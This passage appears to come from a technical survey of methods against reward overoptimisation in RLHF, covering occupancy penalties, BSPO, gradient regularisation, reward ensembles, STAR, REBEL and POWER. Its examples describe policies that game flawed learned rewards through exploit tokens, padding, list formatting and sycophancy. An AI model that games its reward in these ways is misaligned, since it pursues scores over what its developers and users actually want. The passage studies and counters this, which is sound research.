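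The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, yet the right-hand side of the bound is never above zero. Optimising the objective then does no harm but is not guaranteed to help. The method also cannot discover good behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the divergence would be infinite.

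### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Suppose the feeding robot has a small chance at each step of dropping the food, which spoils the meal for good, and that training doubles this chance. The table shows the effect for three discount factors, with longer tasks towards the bottom. The action penalty is the KL divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the trained policy's discounted time.

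| Discount factor | Chance of dropping the food per step | Action penalty (nats) | Share of time with the meal spoilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% → 20% | 0.016 | 47% → 64% |
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.0013 | 50% → 66% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.00013 | 50% → 67% |

The damage is about the same in every row, but the penalty shrinks by a factor of ten each time. If the learned reward wrongly favours the spoilt state, a penalty with a fixed weight will eventually be too small to outweigh that error. Laidlaw and colleagues use a task of this kind to prove a general result about penalties that grow with the average divergence between action distributions, whether that divergence is KL, chi-squared or another of the same family. For any such penalty and any chosen correlation between 0 and 1, there is a task and a learned reward with that correlation for which some policy improves the penalised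 objective but has a lower true return than the reference policy.

The proof relies on averaging the penalty over time. The discounted sum of the action divergence would be between 0.13 and 0.16 nats in every row of the table, and it is never smaller than the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. But a sum also penalises harmless variations at every step, and these add up in a long task.

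The two kinds of penalty are identical in any one-step task, such as a chatbot whose whole reply counts as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL versions of the penalties also match when each token is a separate action, provided that the action penalty is a discounted total. They match because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. A model that uses tools or talks with a user over several turns lacks this property, since its surroundings respond unpredictably.

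### Why chi-squared punishes rare behaviour harder

Switching from KL to chi-squared divergence makes a difference for chatbots. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio of each behaviour's new probability to its old one, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one.

| How many times more common the behaviour has become | Contribution to KL | Contribution to chi-squared |
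|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Penalising the chi-squared divergence prevents much of the problem that Kwa and colleagues found for heavy-tailed rewards, where a policy can gain a lot of learned reward with a tiny KL divergence. Suppose the probability that the learned reward exceeds $x$ is $x^{-3}$, so that one reply in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that raises the share of such replies to one in a thousand gains at least 10 points of average learned reward. Its KL divergence is only 0.02 nats, but the square root of its chi-squared divergence is 1,000. In general, the gain in learned return is at most $\sigma_{\hat r}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a policy cannot gain much while its chi-squared divergence is tiny. This limit fails only if the learned reward has infinite variance, as in the earlier example with $x^{-1.5}$.

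### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the trained policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Its output $d(s,a)$ is trained to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d(s,a)})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d(s,a)})\big].$$

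For each state-action pair, the loss is lowest when $e^{d}=\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. A well-trained discriminator therefore gives $e^d=20$ for a pair that the trained policy visits 20 times as often as the reference policy does.

The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), alternates between two steps. It updates the discriminator on fresh samples from both policies, and then it updates the policy with PPO on the adjusted reward

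$$R'(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\,e^{d(s,a)},$$

where $\widehat{\chi^2}$ is the average of $e^{d}-1$ over the policy's own behaviour. The discriminator is itself a learned network, so its estimates can also be wrong, especially for behaviour that is very rare in the reference samples.

### Results in control tasks and a chatbot

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. The traffic task rewards average speed instead of short journeys. In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the flawed reward leaves out their political drawbacks. The glucose task's reward puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and gets extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. These four rewards are hand-written, while the fifth setting, a chatbot, uses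 a learned reward, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true return over five runs at the best penalty weight. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands, and the occupancy penalties are computed over states and actions together.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
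| No regulariser | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 6.86 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Glucose control is the clearest success. Policies trained with either action penalty did no better than the reference policy, while the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. The KL occupancy penalty did almost as well, so nearly all of that gain came from penalising occupancy rather than from using chi-squared.

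The chi-squared occupancy penalty did less well in the pandemic task, where it closed only 11% of the gap. A penalty on states alone did better there, and KL scored slightly higher than chi-squared, at −10.24 against −10.68. The state-only penalties were unreliable in traffic. Chi-squared scored −2.18, barely above the reference policy. KL had a respectable median of −1.34, but the standard deviation was 22.6, so at least one of the five runs must have failed badly.

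For the chatbot, chi-squared regularisation scored 0.13 higher than KL over five runs each. The standard deviation across runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared, so this is very weak evidence that chi-squared has a higher average, though its scores do seem to vary less.

These are also best-case figures, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true return to choose each penalty weight, which a developer could not do. In their tests, the occupancy and chi-squared penalties seemed to work over a wider range of weights than the action penalties. That matters more in practice than a small advantage at the best weight.

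### Keeping to text the reward model has seen

The reference policy only roughly indicates where a learned reward is accurate. A reward model may have been trained on replies from many language models, and it could score those replies accurately even if the reference policy would rarely write them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the reward model's training data to decide which replies the policy may produce.

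They treat each token as an action. Let $b(a|s)$ be the probability that token $a$ comes next after text $s$ in the reward model's training data. A token is supported if this probability is above zero, and a reply is supported if all its tokens are.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the learned reward is more accurate on supported replies. They collected replies that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training, paired each with the starting model's reply to the same prompt, and checked whether the learned reward ranked the two in the same order as a gold reward model. The share of unsupported replies grew during training. The learned reward agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported replies, about as often as on ordinary test data, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Two repeat runs gave 71.6% against 62.3%, and 74.8% against 59.0%. Support is therefore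 a useful signal of accuracy, but the gap varied from 9 to 18 points across runs, and the learned reward was still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs with supported replies.

### The altered Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO estimate how much reward will follow from each choice. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the discounted return that a policy expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The Bellman operator is the rule for updating such estimates: the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the policy does next. Dai and colleagues change the rule for unsupported tokens:

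$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\hat r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s')}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{if } b(a|s)>0,\\[4pt] Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$, and $Q_{\min}$ is the lowest return possible, which is the lowest reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

Suppose an ordinary word leads to replies with a learned reward of 3, and a stray bracket leads to replies with a reward of 8. Standard training would favour the bracket. If the bracket never follows this text in the training data, the altered operator assigns it the lowest value instead of 8, so the policy learns to avoid it. An unusual word that does follow this text in the data and leads to a reward of 6 keeps its full value. A KL penalty would penalise that word if the reference policy rarely used it.

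Dai and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the altered operator converges to a single set of values. Each exact policy update then chooses only supported tokens, and the policy keeps improving under the learned reward until it is the best policy restricted to those tokens. If a policy already chooses only supported tokens, the alteration does not change their values.

In practice, a network has to estimate $b$. For this, Dai and colleagues keep the reward model's original language-model output, which predicts the next token, and add a second output for the reward. They train both together on the preference data, which takes little extra computation. Because a network rarely predicts a probability of exactly zero, they count a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is below 0.0001. They call the full method Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO).

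### How BSPO compared with other methods

In the main experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled 30,000 pairs of replies. Dai and colleagues trained three reward models on these labels, with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, then used each to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. They compared BSPO with PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, a method that holds the learned reward near a fixed target, and two methods that combine four reward models. Most of the alternatives overoptimised, while BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training and ended highest with all three reward model sizes.

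The number of unsupported tokens per reply rose sharply in the runs that overoptimised and stayed low with BSPO. Gold reward kept rising under BSPO at KL divergences where it had begun to fall for policies trained with a KL penalty. This supports the idea that the reward model's training data cover good replies some distance from the starting policy.

A further test used a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on an existing preference dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won against the starting model.

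| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO on the lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

In direct comparisons of the final policies, BSPO beat PPO 63.1% of the time and the method that used the lowest score 56.8% of the time. The test did not include a method with a KL penalty, which would have been the most useful comparison for most developers.

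BSPO was not very sensitive to its settings. Thresholds of 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001 all prevented overoptimisation, while 0.001 and 0.0000001 slowed improvement. The method still worked when 15% of the reward model's training labels were wrong.

### Supported tokens can still form strange replies

The support condition applies to each token separately, so a reply can satisfy it and still be very unusual as a whole. A 200-token reply in which every token has a probability just above 0.0001 satisfies the condition, but the whole reply has a probability of about $10^{-800}$, and no preference dataset contains anything like it. The worst-case errors that Fluri and colleagues describe could therefore still occur inside the supported region.

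Within that region, BSPO relies entirely on the learned reward. If the exploit in the three-reply example uses an unsupported token, BSPO removes it, and the best policy always gives the helpful reply. But if one labeller's mistake put the exploit into the training data, BSPO doesn't remove it, and the best policy always chooses it. A developer can also add a KL penalty to BSPO.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model. They also point out that if a prompt is unlike any in the reward model's training data, the reward model may be unable to score any reply reliably.

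### From flat optima to accurate rewards

A developer who uses someone else's reward model may not have its training data. Ackermann and colleagues instead use the shape of the learned reward around the current policy. They argue that reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak, where a slight change to a reply, such as odd formatting, greatly raises its score. They therefore steer training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect the learned reward.

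They argue that if small changes in the policy network's parameters barely change the average learned reward, then small changes in the policy's actions should barely change it either. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two actions. Then wherever the learned reward jumps between two nearly identical actions, it must be wrong about the difference in their true rewards.

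The last step has a precise form. Let $P$ be the probability that two actions drawn from the policy are within a distance $\delta$ of each other but have learned rewards more than $K$ apart, where $K$ is greater than $L\delta$. Then the learned reward's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's own behaviour exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P.$$

For example, if the true rewards of nearby actions differ by at most 0.5, but 10% of all pairs consist of nearby actions whose learned rewards differ by more than 3, the excess loss is at least 0.022.

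Sharp changes in a learned reward therefore imply error, but a reward without them can still be wrong. The feeding robot's learned reward, $-d$, changes no faster than the true reward, $-|d|$, so comparing the scores of nearby spoon positions would not reveal the error. The robot can still increase its learned reward by pushing the spoon past the mouth.

The link from parameters to actions also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which suits robot control better than text generation. It is not obvious how to define a small distance between two text replies, though Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring similarity of meaning. They also note that in reasoning tasks, one could argue that only a single correct answer in the required format deserves any reward, in which case the true reward would not vary smoothly. For language models, the theory therefore mainly motivates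 the method, and the evidence for it comes from experiments.

### The finite-difference update

The method subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective. The policy gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the average learned reward fastest, and it is long where the learned reward changes steeply. Differentiating its squared length exactly would take a lot of computation, so Ackermann and colleagues use an established approximation that needs only one extra gradient.

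Write $\phi$ for the policy's parameters and $\ell(\phi)$ for the negative of its average learned reward. Each update takes a small trial step towards lower reward, measures the gradient again, and combines the two measurements:

$$g_1=\nabla\ell(\phi),\qquad g_2=\nabla\ell(\phi+\varepsilon g_1),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\Big(g_1+\kappa\,\frac{g_2-g_1}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the trial step, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the regulariser. If the slope is nearly constant, $g_2$ is close to $g_1$ and the extra term barely changes the update. If the slope changes quickly, the term steers the policy towards places where the slope is gentler. In the mathematics experiments, $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$ were both 0.001, so $g_1$ cancels and the policy follows only $g_2$, the gradient at the trial point.

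The exact gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however sharp. The gradient penalty is therefore the same for sharp and flat peaks once training has fully converged, so it must have its effect earlier in training.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the same replies for both gradients. In their mathematics runs, generating replies took 7.4 seconds per step, while the update took 0.15 seconds with the regulariser and 0.06 seconds without it. Reusing replies is not strictly correct, because the trial policy would have generated slightly different ones, but it gave the best result in a small test, possibly because new replies add noise.

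### Reference resets

Ackermann and colleagues studied reference resets before the explicit penalty. Resets keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current policy, usually every 200 training steps in their experiments. Earlier researchers had introduced resets to stop the KL penalty from outweighing the reward late in training.

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If training converges between resets, each round multiplies every reply's probability by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, so after $k$ rounds the policy is optimal under an ordinary penalty with weight $\beta/k$. In the three-reply example, after ten rounds with $\beta=5$ the policy would produce the exploit 57% of the time, the same as after one round with $\beta=0.5$.

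Real training gave a different result. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to compare the summaries with reference summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won.

| Policy | Before training | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
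| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the tests with the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty weight matched the resets. Lowering the weight in stages helped, but less than the resets did. Since the converged policies should be the same, the benefit must come from the path that training takes.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit of resets to flatness. After each reset, the gradient first grew as the policy improved quickly, then shrank once the learned reward levelled off. The learned reward's loss on the policy's current replies fell as the gradient shrank. These measurements fit the theory, but they do not show that a smaller gradient caused the better accuracy. Resets could also help by keeping later training near a good recent policy.

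### Results of gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues dropped the KL term when they used the explicit penalty. The table compares win rates from their experiment in which a language model both supplied the preferences and judged the replies.

| Policy size | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
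| 3 billion | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The gain of 6.4 points at 3 billion parameters is the largest, but it comes from a single run, and the team tried only two KL weights. At 1.5 billion, they ran the whole process three times, training a new starting policy and reward model each time. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three runs, by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, at 42.4% compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation. The advantage over KL looks real but modest at 1.5 billion, and one run at 3 billion is not enough to tell whether it grows with model size.

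The gains were larger in school mathematics when a small language model judged the answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 67.8% of test problems with gradient regularisation, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty. The smaller policy solved 41.0%, compared with 24.2%. The team carried over conservative settings for both penalties instead of tuning them here, so a tuned KL penalty might have come closer. Without a regulariser, the gradient grew as hacking began, which suggests that a developer could watch it as a warning sign.

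Gradient regularisation also helped when fixed rules supplied the reward. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy solved 56.2% of the problems, up from 52.1% without a regulariser, although it followed the required format slightly less well. Part of the reward was for formatting, and the unregularised policy had concentrated on that easier part. On the hardest fifth of a more difficult problem set, accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000 without the regulariser, but rose from 15.4% to 16.2% with it. The reward was accurate here, so the benefit came from steadier training rather than from avoiding reward errors.

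Ackermann and colleagues warn that a learned reward may have maxima that are flat but wrong. Gradient regularisation could then lead the policy towards them and cause the hacking it is meant to prevent, while a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments, but many biases that reward models share could plausibly take this form. For example, if a reward model favours longer answers, each extra sentence may raise the score only slightly, with no sharp peak.

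### Comparing the three assumptions

None of the three papers tests its method against the other two, so their results cannot be used to rank the methods. The methods make quite different assumptions about where the learned reward is reliable.

| Method | Where it trusts the learned reward | What the developer needs | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy penalty | Where the reference policy often goes | A good reference policy and an estimate of the correlation | Four simulated control tasks and one chatbot task |
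| BSPO | On tokens that the reward's training data support | The reward model's training data | A 7-billion-parameter policy, with learned rewards of 0.8 to 7 billion |
| Gradient regularisation | Where small changes to the policy barely change the learned reward | Only the learned reward | Policies of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters |

For a robot or an agent that acts over many steps, the occupancy penalty has the best evidence. It mainly requires a reference policy that already behaves tolerably, which many control tasks lack. BSPO suits a chatbot whose developer trained the reward model and still has the data. Gradient regularisation is the easiest to add to an existing system, and the only one of the three that needs no description of normal behaviour. It also has the weakest theoretical guarantee, since the learned reward can be wrong even in a flat region.

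The three methods' assumptions fail in different cases, so combining the methods might help. A stray bracket that wrongly raises a judge's score is rare under the reference policy, probably absent from the preference data, and likely to sit on a sharp peak in the learned reward, so any of the three could discourage it. Sycophancy is harder to prevent, because a reply that agrees with a user's mistake can be common under the reference policy, made entirely of supported tokens, and no more sensitive to small changes than an honest reply. All three methods could leave that error almost untouched, because the learned reward is wrong where they assume it is accurate.

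## Regularising the reward model and discounting uncertain rewards

A developer can also change the reward itself, either by training the reward model to make fewer confident mistakes or by lowering the reward wherever it looks unreliable. Lowering it requires some sign of where it might be wrong, such as disagreement among several reward models fitted to the same comparisons.

### Combining several reward models

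An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job and pool their outputs. There are three common ways to pool rewards. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score gives a reply a high reward only if every model rates it highly. Subtracting the spread of the scores, usually the standard deviation, from their average penalises replies on which the models disagree.

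In this invented example, five reward models score four replies.

| Reply | True reward | Five learned rewards | Average | Lowest | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Exploit | −5 | 5, 3, 2, −1, −2 | 1.4 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| Unusual but better | 2 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Padded | 0 | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

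The average ranks the exploit above the ordinary reply. The two cautious rules correct that, but they rank the unusual reply below the ordinary one, even though the unusual reply is better. All three rules put the padded reply first because all five models overrate it by about the same amount.

Pooling also requires the models to use the same zero point, which comparisons do not determine. If one model scores every reply about 100 points higher than the others do, it will never supply the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this with a small addition to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, they minimise

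$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-)\big)+\eta\,\big(\hat r(y^+)+\hat r(y^-)\big)^2,$$

where the small weight $\eta$ pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

### Models that agree until optimisation begins

Eisenstein and colleagues ran experiments in 2023 that are still a useful guide to what ensembles can do. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

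The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty, as each policy adapted to the reward model that trained it.

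Ensembles helped, and more so when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, the summary chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. Averaging the rewards from five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and using five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate language model also preferred the more varied ensemble's summaries, but its preferences did not differ significantly between the two kinds of ensemble on the assistant task.

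Averaging the scores usually worked as well as any other rule, or nearly as well, while taking the lowest score was generally worse. In reinforcement learning, even the varied ensembles did not always prevent overoptimisation.

Some errors survived because every model in the ensemble made them. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, about half the replies were lists, whether the reward came from the whole ensemble or from any one of three of its five members. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the news summaries left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models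 can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

A 2026 test by Wang, Liu and Blanchet was less favourable to ensembles. They trained a chatbot of 0.5 billion parameters five times with each of several methods and recorded the highest gold reward each method reached, relative to the starting policy. Plain PPO with a single reward model reached 1.20, averaging an ensemble reached 0.94, and subtracting the models' disagreement reached 1.00. Excessive caution does not obviously explain the shortfall, because at their peaks both ensemble policies had gained more learned reward than the PPO policy had. The two studies used different models, data and training settings, so this result does not overturn the earlier one, but it does show that an ensemble can do worse than plain PPO with a single reward model.

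### A limit on confidence

An ensemble barely changes how each reward model is trained. A developer can also change the training loss, which matters most when there are few comparisons. With only 100, a network can easily fit every label, and the Bradley-Terry loss then keeps falling as the gap in predicted reward between preferred and rejected clips grows. Training therefore pushes the predicted preferences closer to certainty without any new evidence.

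Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), stop this with a preference-margin term. They treat each recorded choice as only $1-\varepsilon$ certain. If $g$ is the preferred clip's total learned reward minus the other clip's, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-g),$$

which is lowest at $g=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With their usual setting of $\varepsilon=0.05$, the ideal gap is 2.9. Their network gives each step a reward between −1 and 1, and clips last 50 steps, so without the term the gap could grow to 100.

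The margin loss rises when the gap is too wide. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers sets no such limit, because a wider gap always lowers their loss, though by less and less.

The term limits the strength of the reward network's predicted preferences, but does not indicate which feature caused them. In the feeding task, $-d$ and $-|d|$ rank nearly all the recorded clips alike, so limiting the gap between the clips' predicted rewards would not help distinguish these two reward functions.

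### STAR's policy regulariser

Bai and colleagues add a second regulariser for an error that arises during policy training. The estimated returns $Q(s,a)$ can be far too high for actions the agent has never tried. They therefore train a conservative estimate $\hat Q$, which values the next state using only actions in the agent's stored experience $D$:

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[e^{\hat Q(s,a)/\beta}\big].$$

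A large $\beta$ gives roughly the average value of the recorded actions, and a small one gives the value of the best. The conservative estimate then defines a reference policy $\hat\pi(a|s)\propto e^{\hat Q(s,a)}$, and the trained policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot|s))\big].$$

This suits robots that lack a good starting policy, because the reference policy improves as the agent gathers experience. But $\hat Q$ still adds up learned rewards, so it can overestimate the value of a recorded action if the learned reward for that action is too high.

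The main tests used three walking and running tasks and three robot-arm tasks. A program used the true reward to label the comparisons. Running with the Cheetah robot, pressing a button and opening a window each used 100 comparisons. Walker's walking task used 200, the four-legged robot's task used 1,000, and sweeping an object into a hole used 4,000.

Bai and colleagues compared STAR with PEBBLE and two methods that build on PEBBLE, SURF and MRN. SURF creates extra labels from the reward model's confident predictions, and MRN adjusts the reward according to how well the resulting value estimates fit the preferences. A score of 1 means the agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

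| Tasks | PEBBLE | SURF | MRN | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Robot arm | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

Removing each regulariser in turn shows that both contributed. Cheetah's scores are true returns, and the others are success rates.

| Task | Comparisons | Both | No margin term | No policy regulariser | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
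| Opening a window | 100 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweeping | 4,000 | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

The policy regulariser mattered more in all three tasks, so a better reward model cannot account for the whole improvement.

There is only weak evidence that the learned reward itself came closer to the true one. Bai and colleagues plotted both rewards over time as a trained policy acted in two tasks, Cheetah running and window opening. The learned reward followed the true one more closely with the margin term than without it. However, they report no distance between the two rewards, and the plots cover only the trained policy's own behaviour. On Cheetah, estimated returns were 7% too high with STAR, compared with 25% for MRN and 32% for SURF, but this measure mixes errors in the reward with errors in $Q$.

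STAR's advantage was much smaller on fixed datasets with 100 to 1,000 comparisons made by people. Bai and colleagues claim an average improvement of 29.7% on the navigation and locomotion datasets, but in their own results STAR is only about 4% ahead of the best earlier method, DTR. On four robot-arm datasets, STAR averaged 77.0%, slightly below another method, IPL, which averaged 79.3%.

### REBEL's agent-preference term

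Reward training usually treats the comparisons as given, even though the policy trained on the reward will produce the next clips to compare. Chakraborty, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *REBEL*, argue that ignoring this link causes distribution shift. They start from a nested problem: choose the reward that best predicts people's choices between clips from the policy that is optimal for that same reward. Solving this directly is too expensive for large networks, so they simplify it to the loss

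$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r)+\lambda\,J(\pi,\hat r),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss and $J(\pi,\hat r)$ is the current policy's return under the learned reward. They call the second term the agent preference.

It is unclear what this term should do. Minimising the loss lowers the learned reward for whatever the policy currently does, a form of pessimism that might counteract overestimates. But Chakraborty and colleagues say the term favours rewards under which the current policy earns more. That would require the opposite sign and could strengthen a hack that had already begun.

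The simplification also changes the problem considerably. The original penalty was the gap between the best possible learned return and the policy's own, so it was zero for an optimal policy. Chakraborty and colleagues drop the policy's own return, so their penalty applies even to an optimal policy.

They tested REBEL on simulated Walker and Cheetah robots, in tasks such as standing, walking and running. The baselines were PEBBLE alone and PEBBLE with SURF. The preferences came from simulated judges that sometimes made mistakes or were short-sighted. REBEL achieved the highest true return over three runs per method, but the main text gives these returns only as learning curves and does not state the number of comparisons. The team also did not measure whether the learned reward was closer to the true one, so REBEL may have helped for some other reason, such as better exploration.

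### Preserving a language model's hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the numbers it computes for a text before its last layer. Training a reward model on comparisons alone can reshape these states around whatever separates the recorded pairs, including spurious features, and lose information that would help with new replies. Yang and colleagues (2024) regularise the hidden states to make the reward generalise better. The reward model keeps its original text output next to the new reward output, and training minimises

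$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\hat r)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is a loss for generating the preferred replies. Both outputs use the same hidden states, so those states must remain useful for language as well as for ranking.

BSPO's network also has two outputs, but BSPO uses the text output to determine which tokens the data support. Here the text output serves only to improve the reward, and it cannot correct a bias that the judges share.

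### One unlucky comparison

Even a single comparison can do lasting damage if it is the only one about a particular reply. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove this using a task with three options. A has a true reward of 1, while B and C have 0. The developer collects $N$ comparisons, each of which has a $1/N$ chance of comparing A with C and otherwise compares A with B.

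For any $N \geq 2$, there is at least a 37% chance that exactly one comparison involves C. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C wins that comparison 27% of the time. So there is at least about a 10% chance that the only evidence about C wrongly favours it.

The policy chooses each option with probability proportional to $e^\theta$, where each option's $\theta$ must lie between 0 and 1, so no option can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another. DPO fails even though Rashidinejad and Tian give the learner the correct $\theta$ for A and B. No other comparison involves C, so the loss is lowest when C is as likely as the limit allows.

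| Policy | A | B | C | True reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best allowed policy | 58% | 21% | 21% | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| DPO after the unlucky comparison | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The misled policy is closer to the reference policy than the best one is, so measuring its KL divergence does not reveal the problem. Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking, in which a poor option with little data looks better than it is. They prove that IPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, can fail in the same way. They also prove this for χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, when the penalty weight is low.

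This does not contradict the usual guarantees for chi-squared penalties, which assume that the comparisons come from the reference policy. Here the reference policy chooses C a third of the time, but the comparisons rarely include C. Developers who reuse a public preference dataset can easily create this mismatch.

### How POWER resists the unlucky comparison

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy, POWER, trains the policy against an unfavourable but plausible reward. Among rewards that fit the comparisons well, it looks for one under which the policy does badly relative to the preferred replies in the data. The search reduces to a single loss, averaged over the comparisons:

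$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi(y^+)+1}{|y^+|}-\frac{\log\pi(y^-)+1}{|y^-|}\right]\right)-\eta\beta\,\frac{\log\pi(y^+)}{|y^+|}.$$

Here $|y|$ is a reply's length in tokens. The first part resembles DPO without a reference policy. The second part rewards the policy for giving replies that people preferred, so a reply that won many comparisons counts for more than one that won once.

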